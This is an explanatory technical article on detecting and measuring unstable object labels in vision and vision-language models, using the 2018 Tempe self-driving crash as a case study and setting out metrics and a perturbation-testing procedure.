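# Detecting Unstable Object Labels in Vision and Multimodal Models

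## What an unstable label is and where it comes from

An object label is the category that a computer vision model assigns to something in an image, such as "bicycle", "dog" or "pedestrian". Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and programs that read medical scans all depend on these labels. A label is unstable when it changes even though the object has not. Suppose a car's camera films a bicycle standing at the kerb, and within half a second the model labels it "bicycle", then "vehicle", then "bicycle" again. Each change in the label between two inputs that show the same object is called a label flip.

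Label flips matter when a system acts on the label. A self-driving car, for example, has good reason to treat a vehicle at the kerb, which may pull out into the road, differently from a bicycle without a rider, which will not. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) connect rapid changes of classification with erratic driving. Errors of this sort contributed to the fatal crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

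### From the image to the action

The model receives the image of the bicycle as a grid of pixels. A detector, a neural network that finds objects in an image, draws a box around the bicycle and computes a score for every category on a fixed list. The scores might be 0.48 for "bicycle", 0.45 for "vehicle" and 0.07 for all other categories combined. The category with the highest score becomes the label, and its score usually serves as the model's confidence. The margin is the gap between the top two scores, here 0.03. Later parts of the system often receive only the word "bicycle", so they cannot distinguish a margin of 0.03 from one of 0.9. Detectors also discard boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold, so an object can disappear from the output.

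A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, connector layers, and a language model that produces the answer. A tester can ask what is standing at the kerb, offer "bicycle" and "vehicle" as options, and compare the probabilities the model gives them. The more likely option is the label, and the margin is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

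Free-form answers are messier, because the model generates one word or word-piece at a time and each one affects those that follow. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, give an example from a robot's camera. The model's answers before and after a slight change in brightness began identically, but then one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", and they ended with different predicted actions.

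In video, a tracker links detections from successive frames that seem to belong to one object into a track. The system uses the track to estimate the object's speed and forecast where it will go, and the planner uses tracks and forecasts to choose actions such as braking or steering. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of unstable detections causing errors in these later steps. In one, a flickering box leads the tracker to match the wrong detections, which produces an abnormal speed estimate. In another, a shaking box makes a stationary vehicle look as if it is about to merge into traffic. Both examples concern boxes and confidence, but a flipping label can cause similar errors, since many trackers match only detections that share a label.

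To test for flips, an engineer applies perturbations, which are small changes to the input that leave the right answer unchanged, such as a shift of two pixels. Take 100 photographs of bicycles and shift each in ten ways. If 60 of the 1,000 shifted copies get a different label from their original, the flip rate is 6%. If those 60 copies come from 17 of the photographs, the affected share is 17%. The two figures can differ widely, so anyone reporting a model's instability needs to specify which one they mean. Across all the perturbations that Wani and colleagues applied to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, the flip rate was 7.9% and the affected share was 37.6%.

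Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it assigns with confidence 0.8 are correct. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model's outputs or internal signals while the system operates. When it finds a problem, it raises a flag, a signal that the system should not rely on an object's label.

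### Four cases

Over three frames of video, the bicycle at the kerb can produce any of these patterns.

| Case | What is at the kerb | Labels in three frames |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | A bicycle | bicycle, bicycle, bicycle |
| Stable and wrong | A bicycle | vehicle, vehicle, vehicle |
| Unstable | A bicycle | bicycle, vehicle, bicycle |
| Real change | A bicycle, which a person then mounts | bicycle, bicycle, cyclist |

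A consistency test compares a model's outputs only with one another, so a model that labels a bicycle "vehicle" in every frame gets a perfect score. Such consistent errors are common. When Wani and colleagues shifted images by a few pixels, Qwen3-VL-2B answered a multiple-choice question wrongly both before and after the shift in 10,094 of 27,944 trials, about 36%. Answers flipped so rarely that at most a few hundred of these trials can have swapped one wrong answer for another, and the rest repeated the same mistake.

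The unstable case is much easier to catch because a tester can find it without ground truth, meaning the correct label as established by a person. "Bicycle" and "vehicle" (in the sense of a motor vehicle) are incompatible labels because one object cannot be both at once. If a model assigns both to the same unchanged object, at least one label is wrong, and both may be. A tester can use this check on any amount of unannotated footage, but it does not identify which label is wrong.

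But the argument holds only if three conditions are met. The labels must be mutually exclusive, which "dog" and "terrier" are not. The two detections must belong to the same object, which a tracker can get wrong. And the object must not have changed between them. The last two conditions hold automatically when a tester makes the second image by shifting the first, so zero flips is the right target for that test. In video either condition can fail, so zero flips is the wrong target. Once a person mounts a bicycle, for example, the label should change to "cyclist", and a system that kept "bicycle" would be consistently wrong.

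A stable label can still be wrong, but it is more likely to be correct than an unstable one. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that models were right far more often on questions where their answer stayed the same under every perturbation.

### Where the instability comes from

The simplest cause is a near-tie between two labels. A model divides the set of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. The bicycle, with scores of 0.48 and 0.45, is close to a boundary, so almost any disturbance can push it across. Jung and colleagues found the same pattern in written answers. The gap between the two most likely words was below 0.3 at 93% of the points where the altered image changed the model's next word, compared with 12% of other points.

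Near-ties do not explain all unstable labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. Shifting the picture two pixels to the left changed the answer from "yes" to "no". Across a range of small shifts, the probabilities varied widely instead of staying near one half, so something in the network must have amplified the small changes.

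Part of the cause is the way networks discard information about position. A convolutional network, the standard design for vision in the 2010s, slides small pattern detectors across the image. If it kept the response at every position, shifting the image would only shift the responses, and their total would stay the same. To save computation, most such networks keep only every second response, and repeat this at several layers. Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain the effect in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* For example, if a detector responds only when a wheel hub sits exactly at its centre, and its layer keeps only the even-numbered positions, then moving the bicycle one pixel from an even position to an odd one removes the wheel hub from the layer's output.

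In one network, Azulay and Weiss found a combined downsampling factor of 60 in each direction, so they would expect the output to stay exactly the same for only one shift in 3,600. Detectors with smoother responses can remain stable despite this downsampling, but they found that the sharper responses of more modern networks did not. A one-pixel shift of an ordinary crop changed the top label in roughly 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. The 30% figure from the same work comes from harsher tests, such as shrinking the picture and placing it on a black background.

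Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many systems, have their own version of the problem. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) describe in *Alias-Free ViT* how the network first cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each into a single token, a list of numbers that the later layers process as a unit. The patch grid stays fixed when the bicycle moves, so a shift of two pixels moves a strip of the front wheel into the neighbouring patch and changes both tokens.

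Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, tried to cancel this effect by running a network at four grid positions and averaging the results. On street scenes, where the network had to label every pixel, the accuracy score rose only from 52.90 to 53.53, though a change in accuracy is a poor measure of how many pixels had been switching labels.

Better networks are still sensitive to position, though less so. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera by shifting the view one pixel, so that one column of pixels left the image and a new one entered. This changed the label 2% to 6% of the time in five widely used networks, and about 1% of the time in a network built to resist shifts.

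Other causes lie in the scene. A passing van may hide the back half of the bicycle, or the car may approach from behind, where a bicycle is little more than a thin vertical shape. The visual evidence has changed in these cases, so a flip is more excusable than one that follows a two-pixel shift. Researchers have to exclude such frames if they want to attribute flips to the model. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) compared neighbouring video frames in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* and had reviewers reject pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. Flips still occurred in the remaining pairs. In one pair, a detector labelled a fox correctly in the first frame and as a sheep in the nearly identical second frame. The distinction matters less for a planner, because it has to act on the half-hidden bicycle too.

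A car may also carry several sensors, each with its own model. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it captures shape, while a camera captures colour and texture. Engineers at a self-driving company told Kang and colleagues that their lidar and camera models sometimes disagreed. If the system reports the label from whichever model is more confident at the moment, the bicycle's label can alternate even when each model's own label stays the same.

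Sometimes the label list causes the instability. If a list contains both "bicycle" and "vehicle" without defining them, the model may split its score between them, because a bicycle is a vehicle in ordinary English. A cargo bike with an electric motor is hard to classify even with careful definitions. Other lists allow only one label per picture, even when the picture shows several things. A model that alternates between "person" and "bicycle" for a photograph of someone beside a bicycle is correct both times. One of the video collections that Shankar and colleagues used gave a single label per frame, and their annotators had to add missing labels to 834 of 2,030 frames. A tester who doesn't add missing labels will count some correct answers as flips.

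Finally, the same input can produce different outputs. Vision-language models often choose their words partly at random, but testers can usually switch this off. Rounding is harder to control. A computer that keeps three digits will add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this order often depends on how many requests a server processes together in a batch, which varies with how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) notes that a user who sends the same request twice may therefore get different results because other people's requests shared the batch.

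In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) measured how much this affects the labels from text classifiers. At full numerical precision, changing the batch size flipped no labels. At reduced precision, which many services use for speed, it shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between labels, and the flips occurred mostly where the margin was small. Repeating a run under identical conditions gave identical scores.

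Inputs that look identical can also differ. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes a test of one image classifier on five makes of phone. The labels agreed on every phone when the photographs were in PNG format, but disagreement was 0.64% with JPEG files. The researchers suspected this was because the phones decoded the compressed image differently.

A careful test therefore begins by running an identical input many times. The flip rate in those runs is the noise floor. If 3% of labels flip when the image is unchanged, a 3% flip rate after a two-pixel shift is little evidence that the shift caused the flips.

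### Why accuracy does not reveal it

Accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly. The usual test shows the model each image once, so it does not check whether the label would stay the same after a small change to the image. Michaeli and Soudry compared a standard network with a version redesigned to resist image shifts. The standard version had an accuracy of 70.4% and the redesigned version 70.5%. Under random shifts that wrapped the image around at its edges, the standard version's label stayed the same 83.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the redesigned version.

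Measuring accuracy again on the shifted images does little to reveal unstable labels, because flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel out. In shift trials by Wani and colleagues, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right. Accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, although 6.2% of the answers changed.

More accurate models are sometimes more stable, but the relation is too weak to rely on. Jung and colleagues tested two commercial models released in 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on physics questions with pictures. The models scored 93.2% and 91.8% on the original images. Slight changes in brightness altered the answers to 9.6% of questions for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, apparently counting any question whose answer changed under at least one of 15 brightness changes. These rates do not apply to object labels, because the questions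 tested reasoning, but they show that one model can change its answers about twice as often as another when their accuracy differs by only 1.4 points.

Video makes the omission more serious, since a car's camera records each object in dozens of frames and one bad frame may be enough. Shankar and colleagues scored a network on single frames, then on the worst frame within about a third of a second, using only frames that reviewers had judged similar, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. Tracking scores do not make up for the omission either. Wang and colleagues found no evident correlation between the standard detection and tracking scores and their own measure of how steady a detector's boxes and confidence were. They point out that a good tracker smooths over the detector's flicker, so the better the tracker, the less its score reflects that flicker.

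## Deciding which changes of label matter

A flip rate counts every flip equally, but the consequences of a flip depend on what the system does with the label. A warehouse robot that steers around every obstacle in the same way will behave no differently when a label changes from "crate" to "barrel". A car that slows for pedestrians and ignores most objects labelled "other" may kill someone when a pedestrian's label changes to "other". A tester therefore has to find out first which flips would change the system's actions. The fatal crash in Tempe shows that comparing the car's behaviour just before and just after each flip is not enough to do this.

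### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had recorded, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

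| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
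| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The system never labeled her "pedestrian", although it had that label. The NTSB attributed this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. The label change at 5.2 seconds also involved a change of sensor. Radar had labeled her "vehicle", and lidar, detecting her for the first time, labeled her "other".

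To predict where an object would go, the system combined a typical goal for its label with its tracking history (the positions where it had already been detected). A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally received the goal of driving along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's history. When the label became "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, the system therefore predicted that the object would stay where it was. By 3.9 seconds, the system had built up a little history under the same label, and it predicted that the vehicle would drive along the left lane. Then the label started alternating, and the system discarded the history again at each change.

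The system also gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary, so they counted as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. When a woman walking towards the car's lane was labelled "other", the system therefore treated her as a stationary object beside the lane.

None of the flips before 1.5 seconds changed what the car did at that moment. The system placed the object outside the car's path whether it predicted a stationary object or a vehicle in the next lane. A tester who compared the car's actions before and after each flip would have called them all harmless. But the flips made the system lose the history that could have shown her moving steadily across the road.

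The last two label changes did directly affect the car's plans. At 1.5 seconds, the system classified her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. When the label changed to "bicycle" 0.3 seconds later, the system predicted that she would move along the car's lane, and the car could no longer steer around her.

By then it was too late to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was roughly 48 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds before impact and only about 20 metres away at 1.2 seconds, so a correct prediction at the earlier moment could still have prevented the crash.

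A steady label would not have been enough on its own, however. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds, but for nearly all of that time the system wrongly predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

### Other causes and Uber's changes

Several other safeguards failed that night. When the system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms, and the system did not alert the operator when it began. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

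Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

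The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, from six seconds to about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures to prevent operator complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing. The statement of probable cause does not mention label flips, but in a separate finding the NTSB criticised Uber for not managing the risk that the system would misclassify a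 pedestrian and mispredict her path. It is fair to say that the flips contributed to the crash, but calling them the cause would overstate their role.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018, the software labelled the woman as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

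This result does not show how much the saved history helped, because the new version included other changes. That version also labelled her correctly, so the simulation did not test how much the saved history would help while a label was still flipping.

### Sorting label pairs

Whether a change of label matters depends on whether both labels can be true of the same object and whether the system treats them differently. A tester can sort every pair of labels on these two points before running any tests.

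| Kind of pair | Example | Must one label be wrong? | Does the flip matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | "bike" and "bicycle" | No | No, and it should not count as a flip |
| More specific | "vehicle" and "truck" | No | Only if the system treats trucks differently |
| Unknown and known | "other" and "bicycle" | No | It depends on how the system treats "other" |
| Incompatible, same action | "crate" and "barrel", for a robot that steers around both | Yes | It reveals an error but has little effect on safety |
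| Incompatible, different action | "bicycle" and "pedestrian" | Yes | Yes |

A detector with a fixed list of categories rarely produces two names for the same thing, but a vision-language model answering freely often does. *Felis concolor* and *Puma concolor*, for instance, are both scientific names for the cougar. Without a list of synonyms, a tester will count changes of wording as changes of label. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) compiled such a list for *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, which tested whether models could identify organisms, and they accepted any listed synonym in one version of their scoring.

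Labels that differ only in how specific they are can both be true, but a change from one to the other may still matter. If "vehicle" becomes "ambulance", for example, a self-driving car may have to pull over. When the correct label is known, it also matters whether the predicted label is too specific or too general. *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (2013) separates these two errors, and treats a prediction from an unrelated branch of the category tree as a more severe error than one close to the truth. Labelling a van "vehicle" only leaves out a detail, while "truck" adds a false one.

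The label "other" does not contradict any known label, so a test that looks only for contradictions will miss changes to or from it. In the Tempe crash, these changes were among the most damaging. Uber's system assigned "other" to objects it could not identify, but its path prediction treated those objects as stationary. Because a label's name does not show how the planner handles it, the tester has to look that up for each label.

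### Putting a cost on each pair

The next step is to estimate how much harm each confusion could do. The table below gives made-up harm scores from 0 to 10 for a car whose software predicts that vehicles and bicycles will follow their lane, pedestrians will cross the road, and "other" objects will stay still.

| What the object really is | Treated as vehicle | Treated as bicycle | Treated as pedestrian | Treated as "other" |
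|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Pedestrian | 9 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Something else, such as a fallen branch | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The penalty for confusing two categories should depend on which one is correct. Mistaking a pedestrian for a branch may lead a car to drive into her path, whereas the reverse mistake makes it slow down unnecessarily. Often the tester knows that the label flipped between two categories but not which was right. The cautious choice is then to use the higher of the two penalties, which is 10 for pedestrian and "other", 7 for pedestrian and bicycle, and 5 for vehicle and bicycle.

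This method underestimates the danger when both labels are wrong. In Tempe the label alternated between "vehicle" and "other", a pair rated only 5 in this table. But the object was a pedestrian, and labeling a pedestrian as "vehicle" or "other" is rated 9 or 10. When annotators have established the correct label, the tester should use the row for that label instead.

Simulation is more reliable than guesswork for estimating how much harm a label change does. The tester runs the planner three times on a recorded scene, with the object labelled "vehicle" throughout the first run, "other" throughout the second, and alternating between the two in the third. The tester then compares when the car started braking and how close it came to the object. If the two runs with fixed labels differ, the planner's actions depend on the label. If the alternating run is worse than both, the switching itself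 is harmful, as it could be in a system that discards an object's history when its label changes. Each run has to cover the whole encounter, because the early flips in Tempe had no visible effect when they happened. The scenes should also include objects at different distances, since a confusion that is harmless at 100 metres may be fatal at 30.

Weighting flips by how serious they are can separate models that have the same flip rate. Suppose a flip between vehicle and bicycle has a weight of 5, and a flip between pedestrian and "other" has a weight of 10. Two detectors each flip on 60 of 1,000 shifted images, a flip rate of 6%. Detector A flips 50 times between vehicle and bicycle and 10 times between pedestrian and "other", for a weighted total of 50 × 5 + 10 × 10 = 350. Detector B flips 10 times between vehicle and bicycle and 50 times between pedestrian and "other", for a total of 10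 × 5 + 50 × 10 = 550. A report should give the number of flips for each pair as well as the total, because 20 flips between vehicle and bicycle add as much to the total as 10 between pedestrian and "other". The team should also fix the weights before it sees any results, or it could choose weights that favour the model it prefers.

A quicker alternative is to measure how far apart two labels are in a category tree. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) includes a simple score of this kind, which serves as a baseline for more elaborate ones:

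score = (longest path in the tree − steps between the two labels) / longest path in the tree

A score based on tree distance is 1 for identical labels and 0 for the two labels farthest apart. Suppose "object" divides into "vehicle", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", and "vehicle" divides into "car" and "truck". The longest path between labels, such as the one from "car" to "bicycle", has three steps. "Car" and "truck" are two steps apart, so they score 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. "Bicycle" and "pedestrian" get the same score, although confusing those two is much more likely to change what a self-driving car does than confusing a car with a truck. Tree distance is useful for finding recognition errors, but it cannot replace a table built from the planner's behaviour.

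### When broad and narrow labels disagree

Treating "vehicle" and "truck" as a compatible pair assumes that the model's broad and narrow labels are consistent. Vision-language models often give inconsistent labels. For example, a model may identify a plant's species correctly but then assign the plant to the wrong family when asked about the same photograph.

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested this with about a million multiple-choice questions. Each question showed an image and asked for its category at one level of a taxonomy, such as family or species, with four options from that level. To make the questions harder, they chose the three wrong options that a separate model had rated most similar to the image. Their main measure was hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA), the share of images for which the model answers correctly at every level:

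HCA = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[f(xᵢ; Yⱼ) = yᵢⱼ]

N is the number of images, f(xᵢ; Yⱼ) is the model's answer for image i at level j, and yᵢⱼ is the correct answer. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The product Π multiplies these values across all levels, so a single mistake reduces an image's score to 0. The sum Σ adds the scores of all images.

On a set of plant photographs covering 4,271 species and six levels of classification, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, chose the correct species 62.95% of the time. Its HCA, the share of photographs it labeled correctly at every level, was 35.53%. So when GPT-4o got the species right, it got at least one broader category wrong 44% of the time.

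HCA does not distinguish errors from contradictions. Given a photo of a daisy, one model might name a species of rose and then give the genus, family and order of that rose. Another might name the correct daisy species but place it in the rose family. Both would score 0, although only the second contradicted itself.

The gap between species accuracy and HCA helps to separate the two. For every image in the gap, the model got the species right but a broader category wrong, and those two labels cannot both be true. GPT-4o therefore contradicted itself on at least 27% of the plant images. The true figure could be much higher, because the model could also have contradicted itself on images where it got the species wrong.

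A better approach is to count contradictions directly. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) reports the tree-based inconsistency error rate, which is the share of images whose labels do not fit together in the tree. It also reports full-path accuracy, the share of images with correct labels at every level, which is essentially the same as HCA. Two models that are each fully correct on 40 of 100 images have the same full-path accuracy, but their inconsistency rates could be zero and 60% if the labels for the other 60 images always fit together in one model and never do in the other.

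The inconsistency rate would be misleading on multiple-choice questions like those of Tan and colleagues, because the options at each level are chosen separately. If a model mistakes a daisy for a rose, the options for the next question may not include the rose family, which would make a consistent answer impossible. A fair test needs free-form answers or the full list of categories at every level.

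The number of levels affects HCA too. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) also reports the average share of levels that a model gets right. On the plant images, Qwen3-VL-2B was correct on 60% of levels but had an HCA of only 6.5%. If a model had a 60% chance of being right at each of six levels, independently, it would get all six right about 5% of the time. A low HCA can therefore come from moderate error rates at many levels. This may be one reason GPT-4o did better on a set of bird photographs with only four levels, with an HCA of 81.96% and a species accuracy of 87.25%.

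Poorly designed questions can also make a model seem to contradict itself. On a set of everyday objects, GPT-4o chose the most specific label correctly 86.05% of the time but had an HCA of 27.57%. Li, Zheng and Ling (2026) left this set out of their tests in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* because many of the answer options overlap. One question about a desktop computer could offer "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", and accept only "machine". All three are correct, so the questions probably account for part of the gap between the two scores.

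Tan and colleagues also looked for the source of the inconsistency in open models. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal image data recovered the categories well, so the visual information was still there. The language models did poorly even on a text-only version of the test, which suggests they lacked knowledge of the taxonomy. Including the complete bird taxonomy in the prompt did not solve the problem. The researchers warn against extending this explanation to commercial models, whose internals they could not examine.

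### Whether newer models are more consistent

A newer model is not always more consistent. In tests by Tan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B had a higher HCA on animals than its predecessor of the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-32B (32.44% against 26.90%), but a lower one on plants (19.22% against 24.64%). Size had a more regular effect within the Qwen2.5-VL family, where HCA on plants rose from 17.67% with 7 billion parameters to 32.82% with 72 billion.

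Training a model on this problem can help more than making it larger. Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version to work down the taxonomy and name the species, then use that species when answering questions about every level. Its HCA on plants rose from 17.67% to 63.04%, well above GPT-4o's score. Some of the improvement came from recognising more species, but the model also became more consistent. Among images whose species it identified correctly, the share with a mistake at a broader level fell from 58% to 15%.

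The benefit was smaller outside the training data. Li and colleagues trained the model only on plants, and its HCA on animals rose from 19.43% to 43.73%. When it identified an animal species correctly, it still made a mistake at a broader level 28% of the time.

Other methods have produced smaller gains on these large taxonomies. He and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-2B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, which raised its HCA on plants from 6.46% to 9.23%. When the training also pushed the model's internal representations to resemble those of a specialist biology model, HCA reached 12.78%. In *Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models*, He, Tan and Peng (2026) instead penalised internal representations that did not fit the category tree. Their model with 3 billion parameters had an HCA on animals of 15.92%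 before training, 14.06% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions about the categories, and 18.07% with the penalty.

Contradictions can also show up in accuracy figures for separate levels. In biology, an order is a subdivision of a class, so a consistent model that names the correct order must also name the correct class. Its accuracy on orders therefore cannot exceed its accuracy on classes. Yet Rayeed and colleagues found that 9 of 18 open models did better on orders. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, named the correct order 67.3% of the time and the correct class 50.4%.

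Some of that difference comes from the reptile images, which had a class question but no order question. Even if the model got the class wrong for every reptile, its class accuracy on the other images would be only 56%, leaving a difference of 11 percentage points. Strict scoring may explain part of the rest, since it can reject a valid alternative name for a class.

There is less evidence about recent commercial models. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash, among other models, and found that models were generally less accurate on narrower categories. InternVL3, an open model, answered 99.76% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the options were broad classes such as birds and insects, but only 61.18% when they were closely related bird species. These figures measure accuracy at each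 level separately, so they do not show how often a model's broad and narrow labels contradict each other.

A team that plans to use one of these models can measure how often the model's broad and narrow labels contradict each other on the team's own images. It can ask for the two labels in separate questions, using the categories its planner relies on, and count the pairs that cannot both be true, such as "bicycle" and "motor vehicle".

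## Testing with small changes to the image

After deciding which label changes matter, a tester needs to measure how often they happen, and the result depends heavily on the details of the test. Azulay and Weiss moved photographs by one pixel and recorded how often ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, changed its label. The label changed 6% of the time when they moved the crop window and 20% of the time when they shrank the picture and moved it across a black background.

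### The procedure

1. Choose the objects. The images should come from the cameras and places where the system will work, and they should include small, distant and half-hidden objects. Tidy photographs flatter the model. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of an image that closely resembled the training data, but did so nearly 30% of the time for the least similar images.
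2. Choose perturbations that leave the right label unchanged.
3. Fix their sizes before seeing any results, in pixels of the image that the model receives. If software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224, a two-pixel shift of the original becomes about a tenth of a pixel.
4. Measure the noise floor, the flip rate for identical inputs.
5. Run the model on every original and every altered copy, and save all the scores as well as the label.
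6. For a detector, match each box in the altered copy to the original box for the same object.
7. Count the flips and compare them with the noise floor.

To measure the noise floor, the tester runs each unaltered image as many times as there are perturbations, on the same hardware and under the same server load as the real test. If 1% of repeat runs flip the label independently, about 8% of images will look affected after eight repeats, compared with 1% after one, even though nothing has changed. Sending the images through the perturbation software with a shift of zero is also useful, because some programs resize the image or save it again as a JPEG, and either step could flip a label by itself.

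A detector returns many boxes per image, so the tester has to match the boxes from the shifted image to those from the original. The tester first moves the boxes back by the amount of the shift, then pairs those that overlap most. Overlap is usually measured as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and 0.5 is a common minimum for a match. Without the first step, small objects can go unmatched, since a box ten pixels wide that moves five pixels sideways scores only 1/3 against its old position. Changes in brightness leave every object in place, so the tester can compare the boxes directly, as *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) does to rate detectors without annotations.

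The software has to ignore labels when it matches boxes. If it pairs only boxes with the same label, it will count every flip as one lost object and one new one, and the measured flip rate will be zero.

Some objects will have no box in the altered copy. Suppose a detector loses the object in 100 of 1,000 copies and changes its label in 45 of the other 900. The flip rate among matched boxes is 5%, but the report should also state that the detector lost the object in 10% of copies. Otherwise a detector could improve its flip rate by losing the difficult objects. Objects that the detector misses in both runs cause a similar problem. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), a test of detectors that search for whatever object the user names, warns that these joint misses can make agreement between the runs look high.

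### Four measures

Let N be the number of images and K the number of altered copies of each. The i-th original is xᵢ, its k-th copy is xᵢₖ, and ŷ(x) is the model's label for image x. For a detector, N counts objects instead of images. The first two measures are:

flip rate = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ 1[ŷ(xᵢₖ) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ)]

affected share = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷ(xᵢₖ) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ) for at least one k]

Answer entropy measures how widely the labels for one image scatter. If pₐ is the share of runs, including the original, in which the model gives label a, then:

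Hᵢ = −Σₐ pₐ log pₐ

The entropy is zero when every run gives the same label, and it rises as the labels become more numerous and more evenly mixed.

With s₁ as the highest score and s₂ as the second highest, the margin is:

margin(x) = s₁(x) − s₂(x)

The tester needs to state whether the scores are probabilities or log probabilities, since the kerbside bicycle's margin of 0.03 in probability is about 0.06 in log probability.

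The margin can reveal a label that nearly flipped. If the margin drops from 0.4 to 0.02 after a two-pixel shift, the flip rate does not change, but a slightly larger shift might flip the label. *TIVS* (2026) gives a condition that rules out a flip. If the margin can change by at most L for each unit of change in the model's internal features, a perturbation that changes the features by d cannot flip the label when the margin is greater than L × d. L is hard to establish for a large network, so the condition rarely gives a usable guarantee.

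A hypothetical example shows how the measures differ. A tester shifts each of four images in eight ways, making 32 copies, and the label changes from "bicycle" to "vehicle" in four of them.

| Where the flips fall | Flips per image | Flip rate | Affected share | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one image | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 12.5% | 25% | 0.17 |
| One in each image | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12.5% | 100% | 0.35 |

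In the first row, one image is a serious problem and the other three are fine. In the second row, every image has a weak spot, but a random shift will usually miss it.

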